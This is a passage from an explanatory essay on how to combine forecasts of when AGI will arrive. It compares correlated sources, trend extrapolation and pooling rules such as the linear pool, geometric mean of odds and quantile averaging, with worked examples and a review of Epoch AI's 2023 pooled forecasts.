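This is the same formula that reduced the number of AI questions when judging forecasters' accuracy, applied here to the forecasters themselves. It assumes that the sources are equally accurate and get equal weight. The correlation can differ between pairs, because using the average correlation gives the same answer. A more serious assumption is that the forecasts are centred on the truth. If every source is five years too early, their average will also be five years too early, however independent they are otherwise.

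Equal weights are not best when some sources' errors are more correlated with one another than with the rest. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 within the early cluster (company leaders, the AI Futures Project and Metaculus), 0.5 between the two surveys (ESPAI and LEAP), and 0.2 between the two groups. If all five sources are equally accurate, the weights that minimise the expected error are about 15% for each source in the early cluster and 27% for each survey. The early cluster then gets 45% in total, instead of the 60% it would get from equal weights.

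The correlations in that example are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. They should measure whether sources make the same errors, not whether their forecasts agree, because good forecasters also agree when they are right. Estimating them therefore requires several sources' forecasts on the same resolved questions. The XPT provides these for experts and superforecasters. Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated progress in climate technology, which suggests that their errors are positively correlated.

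The size of the correlation would still be very uncertain. If 38 questions showed a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.77, and five sources would count as between 1.2 and 2.1 independent sources. If the 38 questions were only as informative as ten independent questions because their subjects were related, the interval would run from about zero to 0.9, and the five sources could count as one to five.

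Cooke and colleagues cite work on older expert panels in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors. This is only slightly reassuring, because those experts didn't see one another's answers, and people who forecast AGI often do. An average error correlation of 0.5 or more seems a reasonable guess, but a forecast that relies on it should also show the result at 0.2 and 0.8.

### Should one ignore the experts and use trends?

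80,000 Hours thinks nobody deserves deference on when AGI will arrive, because there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses". Its review gives each group some weight, but it prefers to forecast from the underlying trends. The XPT gives this view some support, since even its median forecasts didn't beat a simple extrapolation.

But those questions were about measured quantities a few years ahead. To get from a trend to an AGI date, a forecaster must also judge how long the trend will last and what level counts as AGI. In May 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours, with 80% success. Suppose AGI requires tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) or a year (2,000 hours), and that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four or seven months.

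| Length doubles every | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| Seven months | September 2029 | October 2031 |

The same data give dates three and a half years apart, even assuming that the trend doesn't slow and that completing long software tasks is enough for AGI. XPT teams raised several reasons the trend might slow, including a shortage of training data and diminishing returns that make the final improvements especially hard.

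*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* accepts that trends in computing power and investment contain information about the future. But it finds serious limits in every method, including models built on those trends, and recommends that independent researchers test influential models as thoroughly as climate models are tested.

A trend-based forecast is therefore better used alongside the other sources than in place of them. It should get substantial weight for the next few years, when the trend has little time to change, and less for later decades. It also isn't independent of the AI Futures Project or Metaculus, whose forecasters watch the same trends.

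## How should the distributions be combined, and how much does the rule matter?

A weighted average of the sources' probabilities is the safest default for combining a handful of AGI forecasts, mainly because no single overconfident source can determine the result. The choice of rule matters a lot when the sources are far apart and very little when they roughly agree. In the example worked through here, where they are far apart, changing the rule moves the combined probability of AGI by 2030 from 45% to 28%.

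### Three rules and their formulas

Let *F*ᵢ(*t*) be source *i*'s probability that AGI will have arrived by time *t*, and let *w*ᵢ be that source's weight, where the weights add up to 1.

The *linear pool* averages the probabilities:

*F*(*t*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*t*) + …

The *geometric mean of odds* works with odds, *O* = *F*/(1 − *F*), so a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3 (three to one). It multiplies the sources' odds, each raised to the power of its weight, and converts the result back to a probability:

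*O*(*t*) = *O*₁(*t*)^*w*₁ × *O*₂(*t*)^*w*₂ × …, and *F*(*t*) = *O*(*t*) / (1 + *O*(*t*)).

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

*Quantile averaging* averages dates. If *Q*₁(*p*) is the date by which the first source's probability reaches *p*, then

*Q*(*p*) = *w*₁*Q*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*Q*₂(*p*) + …

On a graph with dates along the bottom and probabilities up the side, the first two rules combine the curves vertically and the third combines them horizontally.

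### One set of forecasts, combined three ways

This example combines the invented survey (median at the end of 2042) and insider (end of 2028) from the discussion of weights with a platform whose median is the end of 2030. In this example, all three already use the same definition of AGI. In each forecast, the odds that AGI has arrived triple whenever the time since the end of 2026 doubles. The platform's odds, for example, are 1 after four years and 3 after eight.

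The survey gives a 10% probability of AGI by the end of 2030, the platform 50% and the insider 75%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 45%. The odds are 1/9, 1 and 3, and the cube root of their product is 0.69, so the geometric mean of odds gives 41%. Quantile averaging averages the dates at which the sources reach the same probability. They reach 28% in 8.7, 2.2 and 1.1 years, an average of four years, which is the end of 2030, so this method gives 28%.

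| | 10% date | Median | 90% date | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | End of 2030 | End of 2042 | End of 2090 | 10% | 66% |
| Platform | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2042 | 50% | 94% |
| Insider | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2034 | 75% | 98% |
| Linear pool | Late 2027 | October 2031 | 2058 | 45% | 86% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Spring 2028 | January 2032 | 2047 | 41% | 92% |
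| Quantile averaging | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2034 | 2056 | 28% | 87% |

The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds give almost the same median, but their 90% dates are 11 years apart. Quantile averaging gives a later median because it averages the dates themselves, and the survey's median is 16 years away, compared with two and four years for the other forecasts. If the survey's median moved from 2042 to 2058, the combined median would move later by about seven months under the linear pool, 16 months under the geometric mean of odds and more than five years under quantile averaging.

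The weights matter about as much as the rule here. Raising the survey's weight from a third to a half, and splitting the rest equally, moves each of the three medians about two years later.

### A source that says "maybe never"

Now suppose the survey also gives a 20% chance that AGI will never arrive, which lowers all its other probabilities by a fifth. The platform's and the insider's forecasts still give a 100% chance that it will arrive eventually.

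| Rule | Combined chance of "never" | Chance by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7% | 82% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0% | 91% |
| Quantile averaging | 20% | 72% |

The linear pool gives a third of the weight to the survey's 20% probability that AGI never arrives. The geometric mean of odds reduces that probability to zero, because the other two sources' odds of eventual arrival are infinite, and multiplying infinity by the survey's odds of 4 still gives infinity. Quantile averaging keeps the full 20%, because the survey's probability of arrival never reaches 81% and so there is no date to average at that level. This would be true even if the survey had only 1% of the weight.

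Both problems have workarounds. If the platform and the insider gave 5% and 1% chances of "never", the geometric mean of odds would also give about 5%. An analyst averaging dates can first average the sources' chances that AGI ever arrives, then average their dates assuming it does. But platforms and insiders seldom give a chance of "never", so the analyst would often have to make up the number that determines the result.

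### Forecasts close to 0% or 100%

Hadshar compares two forecasts of AGI by 2030 that show how much the combined forecast can depend on the rule. The XPT superforecasters gave about 1% in October 2022, and Samotsvety gave 31% in January 2023.

- The linear pool gives (1% + 31%) / 2 = 16%.
- The odds are 0.0101 and 0.449. The square root of their product is 0.067, so the geometric mean of odds gives about 6%.

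The first forecast is about Bostrom affirming that AGI exists and the second is about a hard Turing test, so neither number is a good estimate of anything. The example only shows how the rules combine forecasts that disagree widely.

If the superforecasters had said 0.1% instead of 1%, the linear pool would have barely changed, but the geometric mean of odds would have dropped from 6% to 2%. That sensitivity is useful if they could really tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, which is information the linear pool mostly discards. Otherwise, it lets a careless answer decide the result. There is reason to doubt they could, since superforecasters in the same tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, which it then won.

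The choice of rule should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose one adviser tells a government that the chance of AGI by 2030 is 10%, and another says it is one in a billion. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in 100,000, which would justify almost no preparation. The linear pool gives 5%, and would stay there even if the second adviser lowered their estimate to zero.

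The geometric mean of odds fails if any answer is exactly 0% or 100%, because a single 0%, for example, makes the combined forecast 0%. Many ESPAI respondents gave such answers, so Adamczewski couldn't apply the rule to the survey directly. When he first replaced extreme probabilities with milder ones, the result came close to the ordinary average of probabilities (the linear pool) only if he capped the odds at about ten to one in either direction. He considers that cap severe, since the survey itself asks people for their 10% and 90% dates. The linear pool therefore discards a lot of what confident respondents say, but any milder cap would be just as arbitrary and would change the result.

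### Merging categories and learning from evidence

Statisticians have argued about pooling rules for decades. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classified the rules that had been proposed by then. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds differ on two of the properties that people want from a rule.

The linear pool gives the same answer whether categories are merged before or after pooling. With more than two categories, such as three future periods, the geometric rule takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each category and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

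| | By 2030 | 2031–2050 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kira | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Luis | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Linear pool | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Geometric rule, three categories | 44% | 22% | 34% |

If we merge the last two columns and ask only whether AGI will arrive by 2030, the linear pool still gives 40%, but the geometric pool falls from 44% to 38%, although neither Kira nor Luis has changed their mind. Under the geometric rule, pooling the chance of arrival *by* each year therefore gives a different curve from pooling the chance of arrival *in* each year. The worked example used the first method.

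The geometric mean of odds has its own advantage when all the sources learn the same thing. Suppose one source gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. Then a new system comes out, and both agree that its release is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. Their odds triple, and their probabilities rise to 25% and 75%.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
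|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 56% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 50% | 50% |

With the geometric mean of odds, it makes no difference whether you combine the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. Only geometric averages with fixed weights have this property, known as *external Bayesianity*. It is appealing because the group behaves like one person updating consistently on the evidence.

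A good objection to it is that the news is also evidence about which source to trust. Suppose the news had a 60% chance of appearing if AGI arrives by 2030 and a 20% chance otherwise. The first source then gave it a 24% chance of appearing (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%), and the second gave it 40%. If the weights change in proportion to these probabilities, they go from equal to 37.5% and 62.5%, and the linear pool of the updated forecasts is 56%. The linear pool is therefore also consistent, provided that sources gain weight when they anticipate events better than the others. That seems more sensible than keeping the weights fixed.

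*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool. In one of its examples, someone hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be right, 5.5% is the correct answer. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when both experts are partly right and each has weighed evidence that the other may lack.

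### How wide should the combined forecast be?

A well-known drawback of averaging probabilities is that the result can be underconfident even when each forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, each finds an independent clue, and each moves to 70%. Each clue has multiplied the odds by 7/3, so someone who had both clues would have odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4, which is a probability of 84%. On questions like this, the event will happen 84% of the time, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%.

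Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of different, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and less decisive than it should be. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) reports that the problem gets worse as the forecasts move further apart, and proposes trimming the outermost ones before averaging. With three sources, trimming would leave only the platform's forecast.

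Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extended this analysis to whole distributions in *Combining Predictive Distributions* and found that linear pooling tends to increase the spread, which is an advantage when the individual forecasts are too narrow. Dillon found this kind of overconfidence in Metaculus' forecasts of AI-related quantities. If AGI forecasters are similarly overconfident, their combined forecast needs the extra width that linear pooling adds.

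In principle, one can adjust the width exactly. The *beta-transformed linear pool* first averages the probabilities and then passes the result through an adjustable curve, the cumulative beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*:

*F*(*t*) = *B*_{*α*,*β*}[*wF*₁(*t*) + (1 − *w*)*F*₂(*t*)].

When *α* and *β* are both 1, the curve is a straight line and the result is the ordinary linear pool. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the method to forecasts of when a weather event will happen. The method requires estimating *α*, *β* and *w* from training data, which meteorologists have plenty of but AGI forecasters don't have at all.

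Quantile averaging also avoids the extra width. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares the rules on two bell curves, one centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the other centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The linear pool has two peaks, at about 1 and 3. With equal weights, quantile averaging gives a single bell curve centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.375, about a third of the linear pool's. Yet 2 is very unlikely under both original curves. Similarly, if one person is sure of 2029 and another is sure of 2049, averaging their dates produces a confident forecast of 2039, which neither believes.

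That can still be the best answer if one forecast is too early and the other is too late by about the same amount. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, reports that Lichtendahl and colleagues favoured averaging quantiles, partly because averages of probabilities are generally underconfident. It also cites a 2017 study by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat both linear and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases. Averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities give the same *mean* date, about November 2042 in the worked example, so they differ only in the shape of the distribution around it.

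Others advise against averaging quantiles, and *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) concludes from this disagreement that the choice is an empirical question for each application. It proposes a compromise, averaging the curves along a slanted line instead of vertically or horizontally. The result has a lower variance than the linear pool and, under certain assumptions, a higher variance than quantile averaging. But someone still has to choose the angle, and there are no past cases of AGI to learn it from.

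### Extremising

The example of the two forecasters who both said 70% also shows why people *extremise*, or push a combined probability away from 50%. The usual method raises the combined odds to a power *a* greater than 1. In that example, the right power is 2, because squaring the odds of 7/3 gives a probability of 84%, the same as someone with both clues would have.

If both forecasters had found the same clue, the right answer would have been 70%, and squaring the odds would have made the forecast badly overconfident. The correct power therefore depends on how much of their information they share, which can't be worked out from the forecasts alone.

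Satopää and colleagues tested extremising on 69 geopolitical questions, using answers from about 1,300 forecasters. The extremised geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score of the rules they compared, but the plausible powers ranged widely, from about 1.2 to 3.9. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives a theoretical reason for this result. When forecasters have different amounts of information, a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve the combined forecast than to worsen it. The proof covers only small pushes, applied to a rule very similar to the geometric mean of odds, and the paper says that extremising isn't guaranteed to help.

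Metaculus' resolved questions provide a larger test. The table shows Brier scores on 899 yes-or-no questions, where lower is better.

| Rule | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Mean of probabilities, extremised | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 0.126 | 0.111 |

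The geometric mean of odds beat the mean of probabilities, but most of its advantage seems to come from giving more extreme probabilities. When each rule was extremised by its best power (1.5 to 1.6), they scored almost the same. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every score by more than switching from the mean to the geometric mean did.

The powers in the table were also chosen with hindsight. In a similar test on about 850 questions, a power of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse, because that score penalises confident mistakes heavily. Extremising may have worked mostly because Metaculus forecasters used to be underconfident. They became much better calibrated after 2020, and over about 200 later questions, extremising with a power tuned on the previous 100 did about as well as not extremising.

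Extremising is poorly suited to AGI forecasts because the sources share so much of their information. In the worked example, raising the geometric mean of odds to the power of 1.55 would leave the median at January 2032 but move the 90% date from 2047 to 2039, making the forecast much narrower without any new evidence about AI.

It is unclear whether extremising should raise or lower the forecast. Extremising away from 50% lowers the example's chance of AGI by 2030 from 41% to 36%. But if the sources all started from a base rate of 10% and their evidence moved them upward, the forecast should be extremised away from 10%, and the same power would raise the chance to 65%. On Metaculus, extremising away from the historical share of questions that resolved "yes", 36%, worked better than extremising away from 50%, but nobody has a comparable figure for AGI by 2030.

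### Epoch AI's pooled forecasts of 2023

Epoch AI's literature review is the most complete published attempt to pool AGI forecasts. Its numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but it includes enough detail to show how much each choice mattered. It covered five quantitative models and five judgement-based forecasts. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be essentially right, and each forecaster by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question. Epoch then averaged the staff's weights.

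| Forecast | Average weight | Range of staff weights | Chance of AGI or transformative AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 | 8% |
| Insights | 0.03 | 0–0.15 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0–0.07 | 25% |
| **Judgements** | | | |
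| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra's own forecast | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 | 44% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 | 40% |

The four less familiar models work in very different ways. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats AI research as a long series of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next one is to succeed. The phase transitions model is based on how often the world economy has switched to much faster growth. The insights model extrapolates the rate of important discoveries in AI. The last model estimates when computers could simulate a whole human brain, which isn't really a forecast of AGI.

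Samotsvety got five times the weight of the ESPAI survey. Epoch says most of its staff knew and trusted Samotsvety and Metaculus, but disagreed more about the survey, partly because of its method. The sources also overlap. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus, and Cotra based her own forecast on her biological anchors model.

Few of the sources gave a probability for every year, so Epoch fitted gamma curves to fill the gaps and then pooled the curves. It used the linear pool for the models and the geometric mean of odds for the judgements.

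| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, linear pool | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Judgements, geometric mean of odds | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

The fitting itself affected the results. The models' pooled chance by 2030 is 8%, equal to the highest of the five models' own figures. A weighted average of those figures would be about 6%, so the fitted curves probably don't pass through all the published points.

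Epoch combined the models' forecasts with a linear pool because each model starts from its own assumptions. The overall probability is then the sum of each model's probability times the chance that its assumptions are right. People's all-things-considered forecasts aren't rival sets of assumptions in this way, so for those Epoch used the geometric mean of odds, which it regarded as best practice among forecasters.

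The reasoning for the models is sound only if exactly one of them is right. But someone could believe both that computing power will be cheap enough to train transformative AI and that the economy is due for a phase transition. All five models could also be wrong, and weights that add up to 1 assign no probability to that. Still, a linear pool is easier to defend for models than the alternative, since nobody claims that a model of brain emulation accounts for all the evidence.

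Epoch warned that the pooled dates were sensitive to the staff's weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology", especially for the models. In a rough check using the published figures, neither choice matters much for the judgements. Switching to the linear pool leaves the chance by 2050 at 57% and lowers the chance by 2100 only from 88% to 85%. Using any one staff member's weights instead of the average gives a chance by 2050 of between 54% and 59%.

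The weights given to the models matter a lot. Those of the staff member who trusted biological anchors most would give about a 41% chance by 2050, and those of the one who trusted it least about 16%. Switching from the linear pool to the geometric mean of odds lowers the chance by 2050 from about 29% to 24%, but leaves the chance by 2100 at about 51%. Averaging the models' dates instead changes the result far more. Three of the five models have medians after 2100, one of them after the year 3000, so even the earliest dates consistent with the table would put the average median after 2101. The true figure would probably be much later, because the insights model could add decades on its own, even with only 3% of the weight.
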